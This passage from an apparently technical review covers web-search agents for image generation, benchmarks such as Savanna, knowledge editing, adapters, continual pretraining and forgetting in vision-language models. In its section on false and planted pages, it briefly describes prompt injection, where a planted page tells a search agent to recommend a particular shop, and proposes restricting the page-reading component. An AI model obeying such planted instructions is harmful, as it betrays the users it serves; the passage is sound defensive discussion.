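| Familiar | Qwen-Image | 67.4 | 59.5 | 75.0 |
| Familiar | Flux.2 Klein 9B | 57.8 | 52.3 | 66.4 |
| Need pictures | Qwen-Image-2 | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Need pictures | Qwen-Image | 32.8 | 39.7 | 44.4 |
| Need pictures | Flux.2 Klein 9B | 29.6 | 36.0 | 39.4 |
| Need facts | Qwen-Image-2 | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |
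| Need facts | Qwen-Image | 20.5 | 25.3 | 28.5 |
| Need facts | Flux.2 Klein 9B | 18.9 | 24.0 | 26.6 |

Blind search improved the images for prompts that needed outside knowledge but worsened those for familiar prompts, so its overall benefit depends on the mix of requests. With blind search, Qwen-Image-2 lost 10.3 points on familiar prompts and gained 8.1 on those that required looking up pictures. If these were the only two kinds of prompt, blind search would raise the average score only when more than 10.3/(10.3 + 8.1), or 56%, of prompts required looking up pictures.

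Part of the selective policy's advantage comes from choosing between two pictures. After searching, Gemini 3 Flash compared the pictures made with and without the search results and kept the better one. The same model then graded the final pictures. If search had no effect on average, and the two pictures' scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, keeping the better one would still add about 5.6 points. Qwen-Image-2 gained 5.8 points on the familiar prompts, which by definition needed no search. A fairer comparison would also let the no-search policy make two pictures and keep the better one.

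Wang and colleagues identify two ways in which search results do harm. The first, which they call concept corruption, happens when a poor reference image overrides what the generator has learned about something it can already draw correctly. The second, which they call the copy effect, happens when the generator copies the reference's background, lighting and layout as well as the subject.

### Gate, filter, integrate

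Their solution is a three-step procedure for the search agent.

1. In the gate step, the agent lists what the generator probably can't draw correctly and rates how serious each gap is. It searches only for gaps rated critical or important, with at most three queries. A poster of the Shanghai Tower triggers a search, because generators often get the building's spiral shape wrong. A blue and white porcelain teapot doesn't.
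2. In the filter step, the agent picks the result that fills the gap with the least extra content. For a picture of Atlanta's UV index dashboard, it chose the one result that showed Atlanta's dashboard over a generic one and a clinic's web page.
3. In the integrate step, the agent writes a new prompt that tells the generator what to copy from the reference. For a polar bear in the Sahara beside a dead acacia tree, it said to take the tree's forked branches, cracked bark and hard sunlight from the reference image and invent the rest.

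Wang and colleagues found that a simpler gate, which searches whenever a prompt contains a proper name, would often trigger on the wrong prompts, because generators can already draw many named things and some difficult prompts contain few names.

*Qwen-Image-Agent* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with too much image search. Irrelevant references made pictures worse, and generators handled several references less reliably than one. The agent therefore fetches pictures mainly when the prompt clearly calls for a particular character or person. Instead of relying on the language model's memory, it looks up exact facts, such as dates and names, and facts that change over time. Looking up such facts would also help when a company has changed its name and the language model shows no uncertainty about its outdated answer.

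Search helps a lot on tasks that need it. Zhang and colleagues' test includes tasks that require outside knowledge, such as drawing lesser-known game characters or current stock prices. The agent passed 46.1% of these with search and 7.8% without it. With weaker language models in place of GPT-5.5, it passed only 19.4%, partly because those models wrote worse search queries and combined the results less well.

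### Training the searcher and generator together

The best gate depends on the generator, because a search that helps a weak generator may harm a strong one. Wang and colleagues define what a generator has no need to look up as

$$\mathcal{K}_{\text{int}} = \{\,k : \mathbb{E}[Q(\text{search for } k) - Q(\text{no search})] < \varepsilon\,\}$$

where *k* is a piece of knowledge, *Q* is the quality of the picture, and the average covers all prompts that require *k*. In words, if searching for something improves the picture by less than a small amount *ε*, the agent shouldn't search for it. The boundary of this set moves whenever the generator improves.

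The two models are trained in turn. The searcher, an 8-billion-parameter language model, first learns the three-step procedure from examples. The generator then draws several pictures for each prompt using what the searcher found, and a judge picks the best and the worst. Training makes the generator more likely to produce pictures like the best one. Finally, the searcher tries several approaches to each prompt with the improved generator, and further training reinforces the approaches that led to above-average pictures.

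The results for one small generator, Flux.2 Klein 4B, show what each stage contributed:

| Searcher | Generator | Familiar prompts | Prompts needing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 51.0 | 24.1 |
| None | Trained | 49.9 | 25.0 |
| First version | Original | 54.6 | 26.4 |
| First version | Trained | 54.0 | 29.2 |
| Retrained | Original | 54.6 | 26.8 |
| Retrained | Trained | 56.9 | 31.8 |

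Wang and colleagues say that the generator absorbs stable knowledge during training and the searcher learns to look up the rest. The table only weakly supports the first claim. On prompts that needed knowledge, training raised the generator's score by just 0.9 points without search, but by 2.8 points with the first searcher. The generator therefore seems to have learned mainly to use references better, and only a little about the subjects themselves.

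The second part has better support. Retraining the searcher added 2.6 points when it was paired with the generator it had trained with, but only 0.4 with the original generator. An operator who replaces the generator should therefore expect to adjust the searcher too.

The first searcher scored higher than no search on familiar prompts, so it already avoided the damage from blind search. This suggests a reasonable gate matters more than joint training for preventing that damage, though this generator was not one of the three in the earlier comparison.

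The best combination scored 31.8, less than half of GPT-Image-2's score on the same prompts. On prompts that needed facts rather than pictures, the trained generator produced worse pictures with either searcher than with no search. The small generator may be unable to draw complicated text and diagrams, however good the information is.

### Savanna and requests about this week's news

Most of the subjects in these tests had been around long enough to leave plenty of pictures online. Savanna, a benchmark from October 2026, concentrates on things that had only just appeared. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, built it from news published in July 2026. They made its 500 prompts as follows:

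1. Search the news for each day using 50 general queries, such as "smartphone model product launch", and collect related reports on each story.
2. Have a language model pick something new and visually distinctive from the story.
3. Run an image search for it, limited to results published no later than three days after the article, and have another model check whether each of the eight results shows the right thing.
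4. Keep the item only if at least half of the results are wrong. If too many are right, look in the pictures for a different object that the text doesn't mention.
5. Compare the correct pictures with each other, and drop the item if they show more than one thing.
6. Write a prompt that puts the item in a new scene without describing its appearance.

Three annotators then checked every prompt and its reference picture. One story was about a T-shirt that the fashion model Winnie Harlow wore to the World Cup. Only two of the eight search results for the shirt were wrong, so the procedure moved on to the face-shaped bag Harlow was carrying, for which six were wrong.

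Savanna covers entertainment, sports, fashion, products and culture. It leaves out easy items by design, but it also leaves out items with no correct picture among the eight results, which would be the hardest. Its scores therefore don't show how often search fails on an average new concept.

The benchmark has two scores. The search score is the percentage of prompts for which the agent found a usable picture of the right thing. The generation score for each final picture is

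$$100\,(0.8\,s_{\text{id}} + 0.2\,s_{\text{ctx}})$$

where *s*_id is 1 if the picture shows the right item, 0.2 if it gets a specific feature right but has a serious error, and 0 otherwise. The share of the other requirements that the picture meets, such as the setting, is *s*_ctx. Unlike the grader in World-to-Image, the judge has a true picture for comparison, so its own cutoff matters less. It agreed with human annotators on 98% of search and identity judgments in a sample of 100 images.

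Li and colleagues first tested commercial generators with their built-in web search but no separate agent. GPT-Image-2 scored 26.4, Nano Banana Pro 26.1 and Nano Banana 2 34.9. All three scored below 36, the most a generator could get by always drawing last year's version of a product in exactly the right scene. GPT-Image-2 had scored 71.0 on SearchGen-Bench's prompts. The two tests use different scales, but a generator that does well on rare subjects may not do well on very recent ones.

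The table below gives results for several agents, each with two generators. SCOPE and GenClaw are ready-made agents that connect a commercial language model to search tools. GenEvolve, Gen-Searcher and Ranger-8B are small models trained specifically for search, all starting from the open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Agent | Search score | Generation, Qwen-Image-Edit | Generation, Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
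| GenEvolve | 37.5 | 34.2 | 42.7 |
| SCOPE with GPT-5.4 | 41.1 | 30.2 | 45.1 |
| Gen-Searcher | 43.5 | 37.9 | 47.3 |
| GenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.1 | 34.2 | 44.2 |
| SCOPE with GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 37.3 | 47.6 |
| Ranger-8B | 67.2 | 46.8 | 58.9 |

The best ready-made agent found a correct reference for only about half of the prompts. Ranger-8B, which Li and colleagues trained, found one for about two-thirds. Its references raised Nano Banana Pro's score from 26.1 to 58.9.

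A correct reference still doesn't guarantee a correct picture. Nano Banana Pro would have scored about 74 if it had drawn the item perfectly whenever Ranger found the right reference, and had got only the scene right otherwise. Its actual score was 15 points lower, mostly because of the generator.

### How Ranger-8B finds the right picture

Ranger follows three steps, which Li and colleagues call locate, corroborate and isolate.

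Ranger starts with a text search, even though it needs a picture, because reports about a new product often say who made it and what sets it apart. These details help the agent write a better image query and check the results. For the 2026 bottle of a Zero Sugar drink, Ranger learned from the official announcement that the bottle had a black cap and a new label.

It then checks each candidate picture, along with its title and source page, against these facts. If several candidates remain, it looks for a group that shows the same item. If none remain, or two groups look equally likely, it goes back to text search.

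Finally, it crops the picture if it shows other objects. The best picture of the new bottle also showed cans and glass bottles, which the generator might have copied without the crop.

Li and colleagues made training prompts for Ranger by applying the same procedure to news published between January and June 2026. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt these prompts by following the three steps, then trained Ranger on 15,119 of the successful attempts.

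The training prompts don't overlap in time with the test, but they are of the same kind, which probably gave Ranger an advantage over the other agents. Its lead was smaller on tests by other groups, where it scored 28.2 to Gen-Searcher's 19.8 on Mind-Bench and 27.75 to 26.35 on KnowGen. The main comparison doesn't include a large commercial model following the same three steps, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the steps and how much from the training. An operator could try giving an existing agent these steps as instructions before training a new one.

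Li and colleagues did look at each step separately, with mixed evidence:

- For locating, they counted how often the first image search returned a correct picture among its top four results. Ranger managed 71.7%, compared with 66.0% for GPT-5.1 and 54.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, both of which wrote an image query without searching for text first. The benefit over a strong language model is therefore modest.
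- For corroborating, they looked at the prompts with the most misleading search results. Ranger's search score was 56.4, compared with 40.4 for SCOPE with GPT-6 Astra and 39.7 for GenClaw with Claude Opus 5. But these agents differ in many ways, so the gap can't all be due to this step.
- For isolating, they generated pictures from both the cropped and the full reference for 102 prompts. Cropping raised the identity score by 6.3 points with Qwen-Image-Edit and 3.8 with Nano Banana Pro.

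The cropping test is the cleanest of the three because nothing else changed. But Ranger cropped the reference for only about a fifth of the prompts, so cropping raised Qwen-Image-Edit's overall generation score by only about 1 point. Nearly all of Ranger's advantage must come from finding the right picture.

### What search cannot fix

Image search can fail in the first few days after something new appears, because nobody has published a picture of it or the search engine hasn't indexed one yet. Li and colleagues followed 50 new things from the day of their announcement and ran the same image search for each at several points. The top eight results included a correct picture for 68% of them within 24 hours, 76% on day 3 and 80% on day 7. These percentages are rough because they come from only 50 items. Since about one in five still had no correct picture among the top results after a week,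 an agent must be able to return no picture and instead tell the user that it found no reliable one, or ask the user for one.

**Lookalikes.** A search for a club's new shirt also returns last season's, and a search for a new film may return the poster of an older film with the same title. Even Ranger failed on about 44% of the prompts with the most misleading search results. Fu and colleagues note that retrieval often fails to separate similar-looking pictures. For a new phone, the agent could also fetch a picture of the previous model and list the visible differences before choosing a reference picture, but this won't help if the two phones look identical from the front.

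**False and planted pages.** Before a launch, many leaked prototypes, fan designs and AI-generated pictures appear online, and some pages present these as the real product. Someone may also publish a false page on purpose. A new concept is an easy target because few genuine pages compete with the false one. None of the studies in this section included deliberately false pages in the search results, so they don't show how well agents would resist them.

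Checking several pictures against each other helps only if they come from independent sources. Suppose each of three websites has a 20% chance of showing the wrong design. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three copied the same leaked picture, that chance is still 20%. The agent should therefore trace pictures to their origin and give more weight to the maker's own website than to the number of matching results.

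A planted page can also contain instructions for the agent, such as to recommend a particular shop. This attack, known as prompt injection, can work because the language model reads the page and the user's request as one stream of text and may follow instructions from either. A sensible safeguard is to let the part of the system that reads pages return a name, some facts and a picture, but not send messages or buy anything. The operator should also consider that an image search usually sends the user's photo to another company.

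**Delay and cost.** Zhang and colleagues describe their agent as much slower and more expensive than generating a picture directly, even with some steps running in parallel. World-to-Image generates up to three pictures for each request instead of one. Ranger can make up to eight tool calls, so if each takes two seconds, the user could wait 16 seconds before the generator starts. Training the new concept into the model's weights avoids this wait but has its own drawbacks.

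If the system saved the references it had checked, it wouldn't have to search for a popular product repeatedly. This would help less with the many subjects that users request only once. Saved references also need a date, because the agent may find a better picture a week after the launch.

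## Updating the model's weights

Search has to find a new concept again for every request. If developers train the concept into the model's weights, the model can name it without that delay. They can do this in three ways, which differ mainly in how much of the model changes. An edit corrects a single answer, usually by changing one layer or adding a small memory. An adapter is a small set of added weights that can learn thousands of facts at once. Continued pretraining adjusts all the weights on millions or billions of new image-text pairs. (Learning only a new name's embedding is a smaller step than any of these, because the rest of the model stays frozen.)

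All three can cause forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data.

### Editing a single fact

Suppose a multimodal language model calls the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, an oboe. To correct this, a developer supplies a photo, the question "What is this instrument called?" and the right answer. Ideally, the edit changes this answer and nothing else. Researchers test four properties of the edited model:

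- **Reliability:** it gives the new answer for the photo used in the edit.
- **Generality:** it also gives that answer for other photos of the same thing, or for a reworded question.
- **Locality:** its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.
- **Portability:** it can use the new knowledge in other questions, such as where people play the instrument.

The simplest method is to fine-tune on the corrected example, updating only the last layer of the language model or the connector between it and the image encoder. MEND first trains a second network to convert the gradient from one example into a more targeted weight change. WISE keeps an edited copy of some weights alongside the originals and selects between them for each input. GRACE stores the edit and applies it only when a new input closely resembles the one in the corrected example. SERAC also stores edits, and uses a classifier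 to determine whether a separate model should answer instead of the original.

*MMKE-Bench* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared several editing methods on 2,940 pieces of knowledge, from famous people to referees' gestures and users' own pets. Its scores count matching tokens, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit. On LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuning the last layer scored 48.5% on new pictures of the edited things, but only 18.0% on keeping unrelated answers about pictures unchanged. SERAC scored 33.6% and 99.7% on the same two tests.

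SERAC seems to have rarely applied its edits, which would explain why it preserved the model's other behavior. It scored 35.65% on text-only questions about the edits, almost the same as the 35.68% scored after fine-tuning the connector. The latter must be the unedited model's score, because fine-tuning the connector can't affect a question without a picture.

Many of the edits in this benchmark are also deliberately false. One replaces Zlatan Ibrahimović's picture with Wayne Rooney's and changes the facts to match. The model then has to override something it learned correctly, which is different from learning about a new product. *MMKU-Bench* also uses invented changes, because real examples of updated visual knowledge are scarce.

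### Edits that correct real mistakes

A more realistic test appeared in October 2026. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, collected 3,216 images of 1,090 cultural concepts, such as instruments, dishes and festivals. They edited only concepts that a model had failed to recognise, so every new answer was true. These are the results for 864 separate edits of Qwen3-VL 8B, in per cent:

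| Method | Edited photo | New photo of the same thing | Unrelated picture questions | Facts about the thing, asked with its photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the connector | 98.7 | 22.6 | 78.2 | 20.6 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 100.0 | 70.3 | 84.4 | 15.6 |
| MEND | 93.1 | 85.9 | 80.8 | 13.8 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 6.4 | 99.2 | 17.0 |
| WISE, routing by text | 100.0 | 96.1 | 57.4 | 14.2 |
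| WISE, routing by image | 86.6 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 15.2 |

GRACE mostly memorised one photo. MEND offers the best compromise here because it recognised most new photos and kept about four-fifths of its score on unrelated questions. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off between generality and locality. The paper's method, added to WISE, improved locality for picture questions by 19.2% on the older model MiniGPT-4.

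These locality scores may miss the most likely side effect, which is that the edited model confuses similar older concepts with the new one. Nikandrou and colleagues took the unrelated questions from a general set about everyday photos, and such questions would rarely show whether the model now calls an oboe a nadaswaram. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) looks at finer distinctions and finds that fine-tuning produces the edited answer reliably but does worse on closely related knowledge. The most similar older concepts are therefore worth retesting after an edit, as they are after the model learns a new name.

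Editing also teaches a model little beyond the name. Portability was between 7% and 28% across the models and methods that Nikandrou and colleagues tested. When they compared a sample of answers before and after editing, most were unchanged, and the edits damaged correct answers nearly as often as they corrected wrong ones.

This is surprising because the language model often had the facts already. Before any editing, Gemma 3 27B gave a correct short description of 83% of the concepts from their names but recognised only 43% in photos. One possible explanation is that most of these methods change the later layers, so the model may work out the name only after the earlier layers that recall facts have run.

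The language model has learned no facts about a product launched last month, so it could not give the price even if it linked the photo to the name perfectly. The developer would have to supply such facts separately, for example in the prompt.

### Many edits in a row

A working system needs more than one correction, and the damage accumulates. Du and colleagues found that after ten further edits to LLaVA-1.5's last layer, accuracy on new pictures of the first edited entity fell only from 48.5% to 44.5%. But the score for keeping unrelated text answers unchanged fell from 78.9% to 58.2%, and the score for unrelated picture answers fell from 18.2% to 8.1%.

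Nikandrou and colleagues continued until they had made 250 edits. Performance dropped sharply within the first 50 edits for every method they tested this way. By 250, fine-tuning the last layer had reduced the average score of both Qwen3-VL models to nearly zero.

They also compared early edits with recent ones in the smaller Qwen3-VL model. After fine-tuning the last layer, the model gave the right answer for 19% of the photos from the earliest quarter of edits and 54% from the latest quarter, a clear sign of forgetting. With WISE and text routing, it scored 30% and 25%. Since the recent edits did no better than the old ones, the stored edits were probably interfering with each other. (The 54% is hard to reconcile with an average near zero after 250 edits, so it may come from a shorter run.)

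### Training an adapter

If there are many new concepts, it makes more sense to train on all of them together. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) does this without changing the original weights. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*. The rank *r* sets how much the adapter can change. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights, while an adapter of rank 16 adds 128,000 (0.8%) and one of rank 64 adds 512,000 (3.2%). This reduces the memory needed for training, and the developer can remove the adapter if something goes wrong.

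Fu and colleagues trained adapters on LiveVQA's training set, which has about 104,000 questions on 27,000 pictures. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and tried both LoRA and DoRA, a variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. They also compared three formats for the training examples: short answer, multiple choice, and an answer with a written explanation.

Multiple-choice questions worked best of the three formats. Their accuracy rose quickly and kept improving into the second epoch (pass through the data), while the other two formats stopped improving almost immediately. The claim in the paper's introduction that one epoch is enough is therefore only roughly right. Higher-rank adapters scored 5.4% higher on average.

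These scores mostly measure recall. Fu and colleagues made the 1,500 validation questions by having GPT-4.1 rephrase questions from the training set. A model could do well by remembering the answer that went with a picture, even if it couldn't recognise the same event in another photo. The validation questions were also all multiple-choice, which favoured the models trained on that format.

The effects on other abilities were mixed. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, rose by 4.2 points. Recent news is unlikely to have taught the model much about college subjects such as chemistry, so the gain may come from practice at giving short, direct answers. On MMStar, which tests how well a model uses the image, accuracy fell from 65.80% to 58.16% after training on short answers. It fell with every rank and format tested, then levelled off. Lowering the rank therefore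 doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the loss.

### Adapters and new pictures

*When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test using MMEVOKE, a dataset of 9,422 news stories and Wikipedia entries from 2024 onward. A model trains on one picture and a summary of each story or entry, then answers a question about a different picture. Both tested models date from 2023, so nearly all of this material is newer than the models. Before training on MMEVOKE, one model answered "Porsche" when asked which company makes the car in a photo of a Xiaomi SU7.

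The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the right answer:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| LoRA | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuning the full model | 18.0 | 10.2 |
| Best retrieval method | 40.7 | 32.8 |
| The right text in the prompt | 56.1 | 49.0 |

Putting the right text in the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 51 points. Retrieval achieved about 70% of that gain, full fine-tuning 26% and LoRA 20%. Full fine-tuning may not be better than LoRA, because a response of any length counted as correct if it contained the answer. On a measure that penalises extra words, LLaVA-1.5 scored 18.3 with LoRA and 15.2 with full fine-tuning.

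The contrast with LiveVQA suggests that an adapter can memorise an answer long before it can use the knowledge with another picture. Training on only one picture and one summary per item probably makes this worse, so developers should collect several photos and several differently worded texts for each new concept. Newer models may learn more from the same data, but tests of them should still use pictures that weren't in the training set.

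### Continuing pretraining

An edit or adapter usually leaves the image encoder unchanged. If the encoder can't distinguish the new concepts, or thousands of categories have changed, developers may need to update the whole model. They usually train a new one from scratch on all the old and new data. Garg and colleagues tested a way to update CLIP models with less compute, by continuing to train the last version on a mixture of old and new data.

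Suppose each update costs *C*. Garg and colleagues let the cost of training from scratch grow with the amount of data, so the model for period *t* costs *tC*. Over *T* periods, the two approaches compare as

$$\frac{C + 2C + \dots + TC}{TC} = \frac{T+1}{2}$$

Retraining from scratch takes 2.5 times as much compute as continued training over the four periods of the Flickr and Reddit data, and four times as much over the seven periods of the web data. These savings follow from the compute budgets chosen for the experiment, which tested whether the models trained with less compute were good enough.

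The saving also depends on how many models the developer needs. The seventh update takes *C* of compute, while training the seventh model from scratch takes *7C*. But a developer who needs only one model, at the end of the seven periods, saves nothing by updating, because the seven updates together also take *7C*.

These are the results for the second-largest version of the web data. The ImageNet column shows the final model's accuracy, and the others show average retrieval scores from the matrix of model dates and test dates. The retrieval columns cover different test years, so scores are best compared within a column.

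| Method | Total cost | ImageNet, % | Earlier years, % | Same year, % | Later years, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 7*C* | 44.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
| New data, then average old and new weights | 7*C* | 45.8 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 40.9 |
| New data and a limited sample of old data | 7*C* | 47.7 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| New data and all old data | 7*C* | 48.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| The same with a larger budget | 10.6*C* | 53.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
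| From scratch each year | 28*C* | 53.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

A model that continued training with all the old data included came close to a retrained model on the retrieval tests but scored 4.7 points lower on ImageNet. Giving the continued training more computation reduced that gap to 0.6 points, while still using about 2.7 times less computation than retraining.

Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reduced accuracy here, although developers usually lower it when they fine-tune an existing model. In a smaller version of the experiment, ImageNet accuracy was 24.0% when later updates used the same maximum learning rate as the first, but 19.0% when they used 40% of it. Starting each update at the full rate also worked better than raising the rate gradually, and improved same-year retrieval by 4.3 points in the version shown in the table.

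### Forgetting and how to limit it

The first row of the table shows forgetting. The model trained only on new data did as well as the others on same-year pictures, but scored about 12 points lower on earlier years than the models trained from scratch. Training lowers the error on the examples it includes, and nothing in the new data penalises changes that make old concepts harder to recognise. A developer who tests only the new concepts would miss this loss.

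Fine-tuning can make multimodal language models lose skills as well as facts. Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MMEVOKE made models worse across seven kinds of ability. Some models became much worse at following instructions, which caused further failures on tests that require answers in a particular format.

**Replay**, which mixes old examples into the new training data, is the best-supported remedy in these studies, and it doesn't require keeping all the old data. In the "limited sample" row above, the old data never exceed one year's worth. By the seventh year, the model trains on 3.5 times less data than with full replay but loses only 1.2 points on both ImageNet and earlier years.

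Too much replay can dilute the new material. With a fixed training budget and similar amounts of data each year, only about one-seventh of the training examples in the seventh year are new under full replay, compared with half when the old sample is limited to the size of the new data. This may be why full replay scored slightly lower on same-year pictures.

A random sample of old data seems to be enough for large web collections. Garg and colleagues tried keeping the pairs whose images and captions matched best, or worst, and the results barely changed. With a very small sample, which pairs are kept could matter more. *Continual Retinal Vision-Language Pre-training upon Incremental Imaging Modalities* (2025) describes a model for eye scans that keeps a small, fixed number of old pairs, divided evenly among the earlier types of scan. It groups similar pairs and keeps those closest to the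 centre of each group.

Developers can't always replay old training data. Licences or privacy rules may require them to delete it, and companies that adapt someone else's model often never had it. Both can still replay public image-text data that covers similar subjects.

**Averaging weights** needs no old training data. The developer combines the old and new models into one:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

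A larger *α* protects old knowledge but weakens the update. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, averaging recovered 2.6 points on earlier years, much less than replay did. Two later studies, both covered in the July 2026 survey *Lifelong Representations*, are more favourable to averaging. In FoMo-in-Flux, combining averaging with replay gave the best results of the methods tested. TIME found that a moving average, in which each new model is blended into a running average of the earlier ones, offered the best balance between learning and remembering, and that the exact averaging rule made little difference. As the survey describes these studies, averaging works best as an addition to replay.

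**Distillation** penalises differences between the new model's outputs and the old one's. For CLIP, the penalty compares the two models' tables of image-text similarities on each batch. Compared with training on new data only, distillation raised retrieval on earlier years from 33.0% to 35.4% for the Reddit data but lowered it from 42.2% to 36.6% for the Flickr data. The paper's text reports a 7% improvement on a small version of the web data, but its table shows 25.6% with distillation and 25.7% without. Distillation also used 20% more computation.

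Distillation can also carry over the old model's mistakes. If the old model matches a photo of the new phone with last year's name, the distillation penalty encourages the new model to do the same. When Jiang and colleagues tested distillation in multimodal language models, the results were unstable and forgetting sometimes got worse. The same was true of a method that limits how much the weights most important for earlier tasks can change. Replay worked better, as did dividing the update among several small adapters so that new knowledge interferes less with old.

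### Filtering new data with an old model

Developers have to clean the new image-text pairs before any of this training. As the dated image tests showed, a filter that relies on an old CLIP model can favour old material, and this bias can carry over from one model to the next.

Suppose the filter keeps image-caption pairs with a similarity of at least 0.28, and the old model gives a photo of the Pokémon Quaquaval a similarity of 0.21 to its correct caption. The filter discards the pair. If it discards most pairs showing Quaquaval, the updated model won't learn the name either. If developers then use that model to filter the next batch, the filter will again discard most of the Quaquaval pairs.

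Unlike the CLIP-based "Bestpool" filter, the basic filter that Garg and colleagues tested did not favour old image-caption pairs. It checks only simple properties, such as whether the caption is in English and is longer than two words, and whether the image is large enough.

It is less clear how much this bias harms the finished model. One chart in the same study supports the reported loss on dated retrieval. But in the results table for the largest dataset, the Bestpool models trained with full replay did better on all three retrieval averages, including the one for later years (57.1% against 47.6%). The two comparisons may use different test pairs. Bestpool also removes many bad captions, which could outweigh the loss of some new concepts in an average over all pictures.

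A developer can keep most of the benefit of similarity filtering while exempting pairs whose captions contain a name that first appeared after the filtering model's cutoff. These pairs could go through the basic filter instead, and a person could then check a sample of them for wrong captions. Before starting an expensive training run, it is also worth counting how many pairs for each new concept pass the filter.

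### The gap before the next release

Even training from scratch every year did little to improve scores on pictures from later years, since no training method can teach a model about products that don't exist yet. Every method in the table above scored between 40.9% and 41.8% on those pictures.

More frequent updates shorten the gap but can't close it. Suppose developers release a new model every *P* months, and each release comes *L* months after they stop collecting data. They need that time to clean the data, train the model and test it. A new concept that appears at a random time then waits between *L* and *L + P* months, or on average

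$$\text{average wait} = L + \frac{P}{2}$$

If *L* is four months, yearly releases give an average wait of ten months. Releasing every six months reduces the wait to seven months, and releasing every month reduces it to four and a half. Beyond that point, only faster preparation and testing can shorten the wait much. Monthly releases would require twelve training runs a year, each with its own round of tests for forgetting.

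The real wait is probably longer, because a concept that appears just before data collection ends still has few captioned pictures online. The model may not learn a product launched two weeks before the collection date until the release after next. The tests of financial facts and new Korean words showed the same problem in text.

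## Choosing a repair and accepting it for use

Even with monthly model releases, a new concept goes uncovered for weeks, so an operator usually needs another repair in the meantime. The system can abstain or search, or the operator can describe the concept or train a name for it. Retraining is the long-term fix if the concept still matters by the next release.

### A procedure with five questions

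The table compares the options. The times are rough estimates for a team that already has the necessary tools.

| Repair | Ready in | Best for concepts that matter for | Trustworthy images needed | Works offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Under an hour | Any period, as a stopgap | None | Yes |
| Description | A few hours | Weeks or months | None | Yes |
| Search | Minutes | Days, or a few requests | One, found on request | No |
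| Learned name | A day or two | Months or years | About four | Yes |
| Retraining | Days for an adapter, months for a whole model | Years | Several per concept, often many more | Yes |

The operator can then narrow the list:

1. What does a wrong action cost? If it costs more than a delay, make the system abstain now, and keep it abstaining until a repair passes its test.
2. How soon does the system need to handle the concept? Cross out any repair that would come too late.
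3. May the system go online? If privacy or security rules forbid it, cross out search. Staff can still look things up themselves and copy checked pictures into a local collection.
4. How many trustworthy images exist? Leaked pictures and fan designs don't count.
5. How long will the concept matter? Choose the repair that costs least over that period.

For the last step, suppose each search costs *s*, and training and testing a name costs *F*. Training the name becomes cheaper than searching after *F/s* requests. If a search costs €0.01 and training and testing cost €200, that takes 20,000 requests. A popular phone may get that many within weeks, but most memes never will.

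Retraining can be faster than the table suggests if the update is small. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) calls frequent retraining impractical for meme moderation because people post so much every day that needs labeling. But Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM as Policy*, describe a moderation model that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou updates daily. They collect videos where the model's decision conflicts with users' reports, dislikes or comments. Reviewers decide the correct label, and the model trains on a few hundred of these cases.

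When Kuaishou used the model, user reports fell by 19% and 24% in two versions of the app. The test measured the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the daily updates contributed. Lu and colleagues also cite as evidence for up-to-date training that even RoBERTa, a small text model trained on the platform's data, beat GPT-4o. But in their own results for the same two-way task, GPT-4o scored higher, with 76.2% against RoBERTa's 74.0%.

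### The stakes depend on what the output controls

Mistaking a new product for an old one does little harm in a photo album. In a shop it can lead to a return, and in a pharmacy to the wrong medicine. If a wrong action costs *C*_wrong and asking a person costs *C*_ask, the system should act only when its chance *p* of being right satisfies

$$p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{ask}}}{C_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Suppose asking costs €0.50. If a wrong search result costs the shop €2, the system should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong medicine costs €500, it should answer only when it is more than 99.9% likely to be right. The operator has to estimate this probability from labelled photos, not from the percentages CLIP outputs.

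### Safety training and unfamiliar concepts

An image generator may know a harmful concept well and still lack safety training on it. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this with a method named PSA, which adds small trained layers to a generator and adjusts its strictness to a user profile. They left 21 harmful concepts out of the safety training, including a guillotine execution and a burning cross. They then compared PSA, at its strictest setting, with the original SDXL generator and an earlier safety method. These are the shares of images that a multimodal language model judged unsafe:

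| Generator | Concepts in the safety training, % | Concepts left out, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| SafetyDPO | 48.5 | 62.1 |
| PSA | 12.4 | 35.2 |

The original model produced unsafe images about equally often in both groups, so the omitted concepts weren't harder to suppress. PSA prevented 85% of the original model's unsafe images for concepts included in its training and 59% for omitted concepts. SafetyDPO prevented 42% and 27%. Both methods therefore kept about two-thirds of their effect on omitted concepts, although 21 concepts are too few for a precise estimate.

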